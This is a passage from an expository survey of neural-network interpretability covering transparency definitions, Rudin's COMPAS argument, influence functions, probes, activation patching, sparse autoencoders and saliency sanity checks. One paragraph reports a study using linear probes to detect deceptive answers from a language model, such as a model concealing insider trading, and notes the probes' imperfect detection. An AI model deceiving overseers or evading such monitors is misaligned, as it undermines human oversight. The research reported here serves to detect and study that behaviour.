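The terms still don't correspond exactly. Roscher and colleagues count a network as transparent if its equations can be written down. Gambhir and colleagues rank deep networks as barely interpretable because nobody can follow those equations in practice. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, identifies an ambiguity behind this difference, which is that "transparency" can refer to a property of a system or to what people are in a position to know about it.

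### Tracing a calculation and understanding it

A model can remain opaque to experts with complete access to it. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel studies this kind of opacity rather than secrecy. Functional transparency, in her terms, is knowledge of the algorithm a system follows. This goes further than Montavon and colleagues' functional understanding, which concerns inputs and outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data. A person can have any one of these without the others. Someone who knows the algorithm and code of a balloon-borne telescope may still not notice that cosmic rays have flipped bits in its memory and corrupted the data.

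Anyone who has a network's weights and an input can trace every activation. Creel argues that this still leaves important questions open, such as why the network classified an image correctly and how much each unit contributed. She makes a similar objection to Lipton's simulatability, which she considers ambiguous. If it requires tracing only one path from input to output, a program could count as transparent because one path is easy to trace, such as one that leads straight to an error message. She therefore holds that transparency requires knowing how the parts work together.

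An experiment by Baan and colleagues supports her. They studied a model that summarises news articles and has 64 attention heads, components that determine how strongly the model draws on each word. One head concentrated on locations, which seemed important for a summary. But when they removed the heads one at a time, only the loss of a head dedicated to copying words from the article made a significant difference to the main quality score. With further training, the model performed almost as well without 34 of its heads. An identical model trained from different starting weights had no head for locations. A correct description of the location head would therefore explain little about how the model summarises. Removing heads one at a time could also miss the importance of a job that several heads share, which is another reason to study how parts interact.

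Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks are already explainable. They start from older theories of scientific explanation, such as the deductive-nomological model, in which we explain an event by deducing it from particular facts and at least one general law. For example, a steel ball moves across a table because someone has brought a magnet close and magnetic fields attract ferrous metals. If we replaced that law with a hundred narrower laws that together imply it, the deduction would be harder to follow, but it would still be a deduction from laws and therefore an explanation.

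By this standard, even a very long calculation can explain a network's output. Complexity makes the explanation harder to understand, and interpretation turns it into a more understandable one. This separates having an explanation from understanding it, which people often confuse, but it does not give users what they want. A patient who asked for an explanation would not be satisfied with a printout of several million multiplications.

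### Methods that fall on both sides

Lipton says his division is useful for organising the subject but not absolute, because some post-hoc methods try to find out what particular parameters do. Creel discusses LIME, which builds a local proxy, as a way of making an existing system more transparent.

Fan and colleagues define interpretability as Lipton's three levels of transparency. This definition fits their own survey badly, because one of the survey's classes, explaining by case, may show only that a network treats two patients as similar, which provides none of the three levels.

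Fan and colleagues also change what simulatability means. Lipton requires a person to be able to carry out the calculations, while Fan and colleagues accept an understanding of the whole mechanism within a theoretical framework. Their example is radial basis function networks, whose units typically respond to how close an input is to a stored point. Some of these networks are equivalent to the solution of a known interpolation problem, finding a smooth curve or surface through given data. Someone can know this and still be unable to calculate the output by hand. Theories borrowed from mathematics and physics could provide simulatability in Fan and colleagues' sense but would rarely do so in Lipton's.

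Mechanistic research is the clearest overlap, because it examines a trained model to find out how it works. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) classes it as post-hoc. The paper calls a method intrinsic, or built-in, if its interpretable components lie on the main path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. But h1 in the small network passes this test, because setting it to zero can change the output whether a person designed the unit or discovered its function after training. The test identifies parts that matter to the computation, but it can't be used to determine when someone came to understand them.

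Some mechanistic tools do introduce approximations. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, is a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features. It reproduces the activations with some error, so its features may not be exactly the ones the original network uses.

### Rudin's argument for transparent models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, opposes relying on post-hoc explanations where a mistake can do serious harm, as in medicine or criminal justice. She wants developers to use models that people can follow from the start, because such models provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the models compute.

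Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistyped 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one mistake. She compares it with a list of three rules produced by the learning algorithm CORELS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, COMPAS and the list had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions.

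Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features, and writes that she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. Gambhir and colleagues, however, describe a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and expressivity, the range of functions a model can represent. Both can be right, because a simple model loses no accuracy if a simple function fits the problem, as seems to be the case with the arrest data.

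Interpretability is harder to build into language models. Gao and colleagues report that some language models with built-in interpretability now perform competitively, but each of the five design principles they describe has a drawback, such as less flexibility or more difficult training. Rudin's advice is convincing for a court that wants a risk score but offers little to someone who has to check a chatbot.

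She also gives reasons to distrust post-hoc explanations. In one example, two attention maps of the same photograph, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", look almost the same. They show which part of the photograph the network attends to, but not what it does with that part.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. Suppose, similarly, that every example in a dataset for the small network includes a third number, z, that always equals x1. The formula |z − x2| then matches the network on the whole dataset, although the network never uses z. Changing x1 but not z would show that the formula is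 wrong. High agreement with a model's outputs is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, unless the comparison includes inputs for which the possible explanations predict different outputs.

### Would a perfect explanation be the model itself?

Rudin's best-known argument is more general. She writes that explanations "must be wrong", because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, which nobody would then need. Fan and colleagues later made the same argument.

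It is unclear what a completely faithful explanation has to match. If it only has to match the outputs, the formula |x1 − x2| is a counterexample. But Rudin adds that the original model would then be interpretable, which answers the counterexample. One could also discard the network and use the formula, but finding the formula is post-hoc work. So even on Rudin's terms, post-hoc research can be worthwhile where it leads to a transparent replacement.

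If an explanation has to match the computation, it can be correct without being complete. For example, it is exactly true that h1 outputs the excess of x1 over x2, or zero if there is none, but this statement doesn't describe h2. Erasmus and colleagues distinguish total from partial interpretations, and separately distinguish isomorphic (structure-preserving) from approximative ones, so a partial interpretation doesn't have to be an approximation.

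Rudin's argument works better against explanations in her sense, where a second model is meant to imitate most of what the first one does. If the second model computes a different function, it must be wrong somewhere. She argues that if it is wrong in a tenth of cases, we cannot trust it, because we do not know whether a given explanation is one of the wrong ones.

A common reply is that useful explanations idealise. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, acknowledges that explanations of deep networks often sacrifice completeness, "and even realism", to be interpretable, but argues that this is broadly the right approach. Physicists also use simplified formulas, but they usually know where these fail. Gambhir and colleagues note that users can see from the form of Newton's law of gravity that they should be careful at distances close to zero. Similarly, anyone who knows that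 the local formula x1 − x2 holds only when x1 is at least as large as x2 can rely on it in that region. LIME returns coefficients without such a boundary, so Rudin's objection applies to it much more strongly.

Zerilli's defence is also more persuasive for completeness than for realism. An explanation that leaves out h2 is true but partial, whereas one that attributes the output to z is false, and a defendant could waste an appeal on it. How much opacity matters also depends on the purpose. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem in medicine insofar as it may prevent models from working reliably in new settings or clinicians from making good decisions with them.

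### Four test cases

Rudin distinguishes functions that are too complicated for anyone to comprehend from functions that are proprietary. If a company publishes all the weights of a language model with 7 billion weights, it removes only the secrecy. A person who did one multiplication per second and used each weight just once would need more than 220 years to produce a single word. COMPAS is the opposite case, since it is proprietary but its documentation suggests that people could follow it if its owner released it.

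*Seeing without knowing*, an article on algorithmic accountability, criticises the tendency to equate seeing a system with knowing how it works. Disclosure is still valuable, because researchers need the weights to experiment on hidden units. But Liu and Yang's tests showed that queries alone can be enough to recover a relationship that a network has learned, so Gambhir and colleagues go too far when they say that common proprietary language models can be neither interpreted nor explained because users have no access to them. Distinguishing interpretation from transparency accounts for such cases, since someone can learn a good deal about what a model does even if its inner workings remain obscure.

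An evenly balanced decision tree with 4,095 nodes contains 2,047 questions, but each prediction requires only 11. Lipton suggests that simulatability might depend either on the size of the whole model or on the work needed for one prediction. Rudin similarly notes that a large logical model can have small explanations. A refused loan applicant can follow her 11 answers and see exactly how the tree produced the decision. An auditor who wants to know whether age ever changes the outcome may have to examine all 2,047 questions, and would probably write a program to do it. That program would be a post-hoc method, even though every step of the model is readable. By Creel's standard, the tree as a whole isn't transparent, even if each path is easy to follow.

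The distinction between interpretation and transparency almost vanishes for a saliency map of a linear model. For y = 2x1 − x2, the gradient is (2, −1) at every input, and these are also the model's weights. The post-hoc explanation is therefore the model itself, and it is still useful to someone who didn't know the weights. Multiplying each weight by its input at (3, 1) gives contributions of 6 and −1, which add up to the output, 5. Montavon and colleagues show that this decomposition is exact for any linear model without a constant term. The map would be just as faithful for a model with 10,000 unlabelled inputs, but nobody could say what it meant. In the flu example, the map would faithfully report the model's weight on vaccination, but that weight is misleading about the disease.

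A researcher might recover a circuit from a trained network, meaning a group of units and connections that together carry out an identifiable step. For example, she might find h1 and h2 among thousands of other units and show, by switching them off, that they compute an absolute difference. Her method is post-hoc, and her result concerns the mechanism. If she is right, the network has become more transparent to her, although none of its weights has changed. This is the best argument against treating interpretation and transparency as rival kinds of research. They still differ, because the interpretation is her statement about the circuit, while transparency is the degree to which she can follow the network. A false interpretation would not make the network more transparent to her.

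Rudin's concern about high-stakes decisions applies to the circuit, because the researcher may not know what the model's thousands of other units do. Her objection to imitations doesn't apply directly, because the circuit is part of the original model.

### Disputes about words and disputes about networks

Whether to call the circuit "post-hoc" or "transparent" is a question of wording, since "post-hoc" describes when the researcher worked and "transparent" describes what she can now follow. Whether networks are "explainable" is also largely a question of wording. Erasmus and colleagues and their opponents can agree that the full calculation is available and that people cannot understand it. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) proposes to distinguish kinds of interpretability by which parts of machine learning we want to explain and which parts we use to explain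 them. This would prevent many misunderstandings. For example, explaining one output using the weights is hard to confuse with explaining the weights using the training data.

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, list clarifying the notion of interpretability and explaining its value as separate tasks for philosophers. Better definitions will not settle, for example, whether a court should accept an explanation that is usually right. That depends on the harm done by the exceptions and on whether a simpler model would predict equally well. Researchers can measure how well the simpler model predicts, but people may reasonably disagree about how much harm is acceptable.

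Researchers also have a substantive disagreement about how far mechanistic research can go. Gao and colleagues accept that intervening on a network's internal parts gives more faithful local explanations than most post-hoc methods, but they think these findings are hard to combine into an account of the model's overall behaviour. Creel's standard requires such an account. Explaining the small network takes only one sentence about h1, one about h2 and a third about their sum. Nobody yet knows how many such sentences a language model would need, or whether a person could understand them together.

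## What model inspection involves

Researchers have to extract facts from a network before they can describe its parts accurately, and surveys call this extraction model inspection. Guidotti and colleagues use the term for the problem of showing how some property of a model behaves, by whatever method, while Fan and colleagues use it for a class of outside procedures.

Two of the methods Guidotti and colleagues describe need no access to the inside of the model. In sensitivity analysis, a researcher varies the inputs and records how much the output varies. A partial dependence plot shows the average output for each value of one input. To draw it for x1 in the absolute-difference network, she sets x1 to some value, runs the network with every x2 in her dataset and averages the results. If the dataset contains only (3, 1) and (1, 3), then x2 is either 1 or 3, and the average is

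(|x1 − 1| + |x1 − 3|) / 2.

This equals 1 for every x1 between 1 and 3, so the plot is flat there, as if x1 did not matter. Goldstein and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing a separate curve for each example. Their plot would show two Vs, one with its lowest point at x1 = 1 and the other at x1 = 3. Fan and colleagues place both kinds of plot under saliency, though the other survey treats such plots as a standard example of inspection.

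Statistics are a weak reason for Fan and colleagues to trust inspection more than feature analysis, because some of their own examples of feature analysis also use statistics. Bau and colleagues measure how much the image area that activates a unit overlaps with objects people have outlined. Zhou and colleagues cover parts of each image in 5,000 ways and measure the change in a unit's activation. These results are at least as easy to check as most results from inspection methods. A precise formula can still give wrong answers, as researchers found with influence functions.

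### Influence functions

A developer may want to know which training examples are responsible for an output. She could delete one example, retrain the model and compare the results, but she would need a separate training run for every example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. Suppose training has found the parameters θ with the lowest average loss on n examples. Giving an example z a little extra weight ε tilts the loss, and the best parameters move to a new place, at the rate

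dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) gives how fast the loss on z changes with each parameter. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss and describes how sharply that loss curves. Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted shift in the parameters is (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The simplest case is a model with one parameter, m, that has to fit the numbers 1, 2 and 6. With the loss (z − m)², the best m is their mean, 3. The gradient for the example 6 is 2(3 − 6) = −6, and H is 2. The predicted shift from removing 6 is therefore

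(1/3) · (1/2) · (−6) = −1.

The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true shift is −1.5. The prediction is too small because it uses the curvature of the loss with all three examples present. Removing 6 also removes a third of that curvature, which reduces H from 2 to 4/3, and with that value the same calculation gives exactly −1.5. In a larger dataset, one example contributes much less to the curvature, so for a mean of 55,000 numbers the error would be negligible.

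The predicted effect on a test example is the shift multiplied by the gradient of the test loss. For a test value of 2, the loss is 1 and its gradient is 2(3 − 2) = 2, so the predicted change is 2 · (−1) = −2. That would make the loss −1, which is impossible because the loss is a square. The actual loss falls to 0.25. The formula is a straight-line approximation, so it becomes unreliable when the change is large.

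Inverting the Hessian of a neural network with p parameters takes around p³ operations, so Koh and Liang approximated the result without calculating the full matrix. The theory also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which is rarely true of neural networks. They therefore used damping, which adds a constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make the matrix invertible. They tested the method on an image network of about 2,600 parameters whose training had not converged. For the 100 most influential examples, the predicted changes in loss correlated at 0.86 with the changes they measured by retraining.

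Influence functions can uncover problems that are hard to see in a model's parameters. Koh and Liang trained a linear classifier to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital. They deliberately left only four children in the training data, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model misjudged many children in the test data. The parameters gave little sign of the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. But when they calculated each training example's influence on one of the wrong predictions, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential example.

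### The dispute over fragility

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared predicted and measured effects across many networks, mainly by rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and around 0 if they are unrelated. For a small network that classifies irises, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training) and 0.51 without. For one network trained on small colour photographs, though, it was higher without weight decay. On handwritten digits, it was 0.87 for a network like Koh and Liang's but only 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. Both digit figures are for the test image with the highest loss, and most networks had lower correlations on a more typical image.

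On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, correlations were below 0.15. But Basu and colleagues also doubted the measurements they were comparing against. When they trained the network for two more passes with no images removed, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. Changes of that size could easily hide the effect of deleting a single photograph.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that retraining is the wrong comparison. They identified five reasons why its results differ from the formula's. First, retraining often starts from new random weights, while the formula starts from the trained ones. Second, the formula includes damping, which keeps the parameters close to their old values. Third, developers often stop training early, so retraining can include the effect of training for longer. Fourth,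 the formula is only a straight-line approximation. Fifth, software approximates the inverse of H. In their experiments, the first three accounted for most of the discrepancy.

They proposed a different comparison, the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the θ that minimises

(1/N) Σ D(f(θ, xi), f(θs, xi)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θs‖²,

where N is the number of training examples and θs are the trained parameters. With squared error, D is the squared difference between the new and old predictions. The first term keeps the predictions as they were, the second makes the network worse at z, and the third keeps the parameters close to θs. For the mean of 1, 2 and 6, with ε = 1/3 and no damping, the solution is 1.5, the same as after retraining. The whole error in that case therefore comes from the straight-line approximation.

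In neural networks, the two comparisons give very different results. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, the table shows the rank correlation between Bae and colleagues' influence estimates and the measured changes in loss.

| Network | Retrained from the original starting weights | Retrained from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
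| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 randomly chosen examples per network, and most random examples probably have very small effects. Koh and Liang tested the most influential examples, and Basu and colleagues also found better agreement for those. The choice of examples may therefore explain part of the conflict. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues still considered the reason for the fragility unclear in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023).

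The reply is convincing for some uses. Someone looking for mislabelled examples needs to know which ones the trained network depends on most, and the PBRF is a reasonable measure of that. But a good match with the PBRF doesn't help an author who wants to know whether a model would have produced a passage without her book in its training data, because that is a question about retraining.

### Tracing outputs to training data since 2025

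*MAGIC* (2025), by Ilyas and Engstrom, aims to predict the effect of actually retraining the model. The method differentiates through the entire training run to calculate a metagradient, which measures how an output would respond to a small change in the weight of each training example. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), a single metagradient gives predictions for every possible subset of the data, and these predictions have proved almost perfect. This suggests that much of the inaccuracy of earlier methods came from using only the end of training. However, MAGIC has to go forwards and backwards through the training run for each test example, and it works only for training procedures that are smooth in a technical sense.

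*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes a common test for such methods, the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of the data and record its output on a test example each time. They also predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predictions and outputs, averaged over test examples. Because the test compares groups, it doesn't require measuring the tiny effects of single deletions, but it assumes that the effects of examples add up. This assumption can fail when two documents contain the same fact, because removing only one may change nothing even if removing both would remove the fact from the model.

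Most work on language models still relies on estimates that take less computation. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which such estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether three influence methods highly rank the sentences from which a model learned a preference. They chose a property, such as the use of reflexive pronouns in sentences like "The boy hurt himself", and trained one model on all their data and another without the sentences that had this property. If only the first model preferred correct sentences to incorrect ones, it had learned the preference from the removed sentences, so the methods should rank those sentences highly.

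They did this for grammar and for facts, with training sets of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The highly ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the property itself. How often they did depended on the property, the model's size and the method. For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. A high influence score is therefore a reason to read a document, but not proof that the model learned the fact from it.

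### Finding groups of failures

Influence functions start from a known output, while other inspection methods search for inputs on which the network is likely to fail. Fan and colleagues describe a procedure by Bansal and colleagues in which people use yes-or-no attributes to label every image the network got wrong. An algorithm then groups images with similar attributes, so each group represents one kind of failure. When a new image resembles a group, the system can warn the user not to trust the prediction.

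Suppose training had included only examples where x1 is larger than x2. The output weight of h2 would still have its starting value of 0.5, and the network would compute h1 + 0.5 · h2. It would be right at (3, 1) but output 1 instead of 2 at (1, 3). If a developer tested the network on a range of inputs and grouped the failures by which number was larger, all of them would be in the group where x2 is larger. The developer would then know what data to add, but not which weight is wrong.

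Failures are harder to find when the network is confident. Lakkaraju and colleagues assumed that confident mistakes come from systematic bias rather than chance, so they should occur in groups. Their method divides the images into groups and chooses which group to sample next. This choice resembles a gambler's decision whether to keep playing the best slot machine so far or try another. Zhang and colleagues take a third approach, comparing the relationships a network has learned between attributes with those that people know to be true, such as that fire is hot and ice is cold.

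All three depend on someone choosing suitable attributes or groups. Guidotti and colleagues repeat a story about a classifier for enemy and friendly tanks that did well in tests and badly in the field. The photographs of enemy tanks came from overcast days and those of friendly tanks from sunny ones. Labelling failures by weather, rather than by type of tank, would have revealed this.

### Critical routes

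Wang and colleagues (2018) looked for the part of a network that is needed for a particular output. In the version Fan and colleagues give, each unit has a gate that is either open (1) or closed (0), and a closed gate sets the unit's activation to zero. For an input x, the method searches for the lists of gate values λ1, …, λK, one for each layer, that minimise

d(f(x), f(x; λ1, …, λK)) + γ Σ ‖λk‖₁.

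The first term measures how much the output changes when some gates are closed. The second counts the open gates, and γ sets the penalty for each. The units whose gates stay open form the critical route for that input.

In the small network only h1 and h2 need gates, so there are four possibilities. In the table, d is the squared change in output.

| Open gates | Output at (3, 1) | Cost at (3, 1) | Output at (1, 3) | Cost at (1, 3) |
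|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 2 | 2γ | 2 | 2γ |
| h1 only | 2 | γ | 0 | 4 + γ |
| h2 only | 0 | 4 + γ | 2 | γ |
| Neither | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If γ is between 0 and 4, the critical route is h1 for the input (3, 1) and h2 for (1, 3). The effect of deleting a unit can also depend on the input. Deleting h2 changes nothing at (3, 1), because its activation there is already 0. At (1, 3), deleting h2 reduces y from 2 to 0, because h2 supplies the entire output.

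Critical routes differ between inputs, which matters for Fan and colleagues' claim that they help to compress a network faithfully. A compressed network that kept only h1 would match the original whenever x1 is the larger number, but output 0 whenever x2 is larger. To compress a network safely, developers have to combine the routes for all the inputs it may receive, and the more varied the inputs are, the less they can remove. If γ is above 4, closing both gates minimizes the objective in the example, although the output is then wrong.

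### Concept activation vectors

A route consists of units, but people usually think in concepts. Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors to measure how strongly a concept, such as stripes, affects a class, such as zebras. They collect images that show the concept and others that don't, run the network on all of them and record the activations in one layer, l. Next, they train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the boundary between them, pointing towards the side with the concept. The sensitivity of class k to the concept at input x is

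S(x) = ∇h(f_l(x)) · v.

Here f_l(x) is the vector of activations at layer l, and h is the rest of the network, which maps those activations to the score for class k. S(x) is therefore the rate at which the score changes as the activations move a little in the direction of the concept. Kim and colleagues then calculate the proportion of images in the class for which S(x) is positive.

Fan and colleagues instead describe h as the output of the linear classifier. That cannot be right, because a linear function changes at the same rate everywhere, so S(x) would be the same for every image. It would depend only on the classifier and would not measure how the network uses the concept.

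The small network illustrates the difference. Take the concept "x1 is larger than x2". In the hidden layer, inputs with the concept have activations such as (2, 0), and inputs without it have activations such as (0, 2). A line through equal values of h1 and h2 separates them perfectly, so v is (1, −1)/√2. The output is h1 + h2, which has the gradient (1, 1), and

S(x) = (1 · 1 + 1 · (−1))/√2 = 0.

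The hidden layer contains the concept, but the output is not sensitive to it, as expected for an absolute difference. For the concept "the two numbers are far apart", v would be (1, 1)/√2 and S(x) would be √2 for every input.

One weakness is that the activations may move to values no input can produce. For example, a step from (2, 0) in the direction (1, −1) makes h2 negative, but ReLU outputs are never negative. The vector also depends on the examples people chose to represent the concept. If most of the striped images show animals, v may partly represent animals.

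### Relational graphs

You and colleagues (2020) studied the architecture of networks without asking what any unit represents. They described a network as a graph in which each node stands for a group of units and each edge means that two groups exchange information. They varied the graph to produce many architectures, then trained and compared them. According to Fan and colleagues, performance was correlated with the graph's clustering coefficient and average path length. The clustering coefficient measures how often two neighbours of a node are also neighbours of each other. The average path length is the number of steps in the shortest route between two nodes, averaged over all pairs. In a triangle, both equal 1. In a chain of three nodes, the clustering coefficient is 0 and the average path length is 4/3.

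This result could help someone design a network, but it doesn't fit well under post-hoc inspection. The graph exists before training, and two networks with the same graph but different weights may compute entirely different functions. A correlation across architectures also cannot show why a particular network performs well.

### Probes and patching in language models

Work on language models now concentrates on what their activations represent and which activations affect the output. To build a linear probe, a researcher trains a linear classifier to predict from a layer's activations whether an input has some property, as in the first half of Kim and colleagues' method. If the probe predicts accurately on new inputs, the layer contains information about the property that a weighted sum of its activations can extract.

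In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes could detect deceptive answers from Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They trained the probes on simple examples and tested them on more realistic ones, such as a model concealing insider trading. When they set the threshold to falsely flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive answers. They still considered this too unreliable as a defence.

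Such a probe can help detect deception without showing how the model deceives anyone. In the small network, a probe can use h1 − h2 to identify the larger input, but the output doesn't depend on which input is larger. An accurate probe therefore shows only that the information is present. Sometimes its accuracy may not even reflect anything the network learned, so researchers compare probes with randomised controls.

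Activation patching tests whether a part of the network affects its output. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other and measures the change in output. The small network outputs 2 at (3, 1) and 4 at (5, 1). Copying h1 from the second run into the first raises the output from 2 to 4, while copying h2 changes nothing. So h1 accounts for the whole difference in output between these two runs.

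The choice of the second input matters. If it is (1, 3), where h2 is 2, copying h2 into the run at (3, 1) also produces an output of 4, although both original runs gave 2. But h1 and h2 are now both 2, which never happens in normal use. The experiment correctly shows what the rest of the calculation does with these activations, but we learn little from it about how the network handles real inputs.

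In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a related intervention on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it completed with "Austin". When they replaced internal features associated with Texas with features associated with California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had identified the state as an intermediate step. A probe for "Texas" could not have shown that the answer depended on this step.

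### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

Because single units often respond to several unrelated things, researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for more meaningful parts. Given a layer's activations a, the autoencoder calculates a longer list of features f and uses them to reconstruct the activations:

f = ReLU(We a + be)
â = Wd f + bd.

The matrices We and Wd and the constants be and bd come from training, which minimises

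‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few features at a time. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each feature and try to describe what those inputs have in common.

Suppose another version of the small network stored u = h1 + h2 and v = h1 − h2 instead of h1 and h2. For the input (3, 1), u and v are both 2, and for (1, 3) they are 2 and −2, so both units are active for each input. An autoencoder could learn the features ReLU((u + v)/2) and ReLU((u − v)/2), which equal h1 and h2, and only one is active at a time. These features are easier to describe, but the network can produce its output by copying u, without calculating either of them. Features that reconstruct the activations well may therefore differ from the quantities the network uses, so researchers still have to test them with interventions.

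Sparse autoencoders have also had mixed results in practical use. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. They expected the features to help in difficult conditions, such as few examples or many wrong labels. The features occasionally did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. Autoencoders may still be useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to test for, since a probe requires a researcher to name the property in advance.

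To find a circuit, researchers often choose a set of inputs for some task, a second set for comparison, and a measure of how well the network performs. They go through the connections one at a time, replacing the signal each one carries with the signal it carries on a comparison input. If performance hardly changes, they leave the connection out of the circuit. Finally, they test whether the remaining connections can do the task without the rest of the network.

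If x1 is larger than x2 in every input used, the procedure will keep h1 and discard h2. The resulting circuit computes x1 − x2 correctly on those inputs but fails on others, so a circuit is only as general as the inputs used to find it. Where two parts do the same job, the procedure may keep whichever it tests last, so a different order would give a different circuit.

For language models, Lindsey and colleagues trace circuits for one prompt at a time. They first build a replacement model whose features are easier to interpret, then draw a graph of how these features affect each other and the answer. Because the replacement is imperfect, they check important steps by intervening on the original model, as in the Dallas example. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A successful graph explains the answer to only one prompt, so researchers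 need further experiments to find out whether the model uses the same steps for other cities.

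## How to tell a finding about the network from an artefact of the method

An inspection method nearly always produces a result. A saliency method highlights some pixels, an autoencoder finds features and a circuit search keeps some connections, even if the network has learned nothing. Researchers therefore disagree about how much these results reveal. Some findings correctly predict what happens when someone changes the network, but the same methods have also given plausible results in experiments where there was nothing to find.

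### Correlation, sufficiency and necessity

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a system of AI agents to investigate how Pythia-1B, a small language model, distinguishes facts from people's false beliefs. For example, a prompt might say that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. The model then has to answer either where the final is or where James thinks it is. Setting the output of one attention head to zero reduced accuracy on beliefs from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on facts was still 0.71 and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Removing three other heads reduced accuracy on facts from 0.78 to 0.21 but raised accuracy on beliefs to 1.00. This pattern would be hard to explain if the heads had nothing to do with the two tasks.

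These deletions test whether a part is necessary for an answer. Other experiments show only that a part correlates with the answer, or that changing it is sufficient to produce the answer. Take a network with one input x, which is always positive, and three hidden units:

a = ReLU(x)
b = ReLU(x)
c = ReLU(−x)
y = a + 2c

For positive inputs c is always 0, so the network outputs x. Nothing connects b to the output.

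| Unit | Varies with the output | Can change the output | Output is wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| b | Yes | No | No |
| c | No | Yes | No |

A probe could read the answer from b, but that would show only a correlation. At x = 1, setting c to 2 raises the output from 1 to 5, so changing c is sufficient to change the answer, even though the network never uses c in practice. Only a is necessary. Researchers tested sufficiency when they replaced Texas features with California features in Claude. Deletion can also mislead, because removing a would change nothing if another component took over its role.

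### Saliency maps of random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output layer to the input. A map that describes what the network learned should change as the learned weights are replaced.

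The gradient and GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer to score regions of the image, both passed this test. Guided BackProp, which calculates the gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the results of GradCAM and Guided BackProp, also failed.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise shuffled labels for the training images. These networks were more than 95% accurate on the training images and no better than chance on new ones. Guided BackProp still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer.

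With integrated gradients, and with the method that multiplies the gradient by the input, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps after several stages of randomisation. But the signs of the scores had changed, and when Adebayo and colleagues took the signs into account, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. The outline survives because these methods multiply by the input. At (3, 0), for example, x2 gets a score of 0 whatever the weights are. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel is 0, so the shape of the digit appears in the map of any network. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, produced similar pictures.

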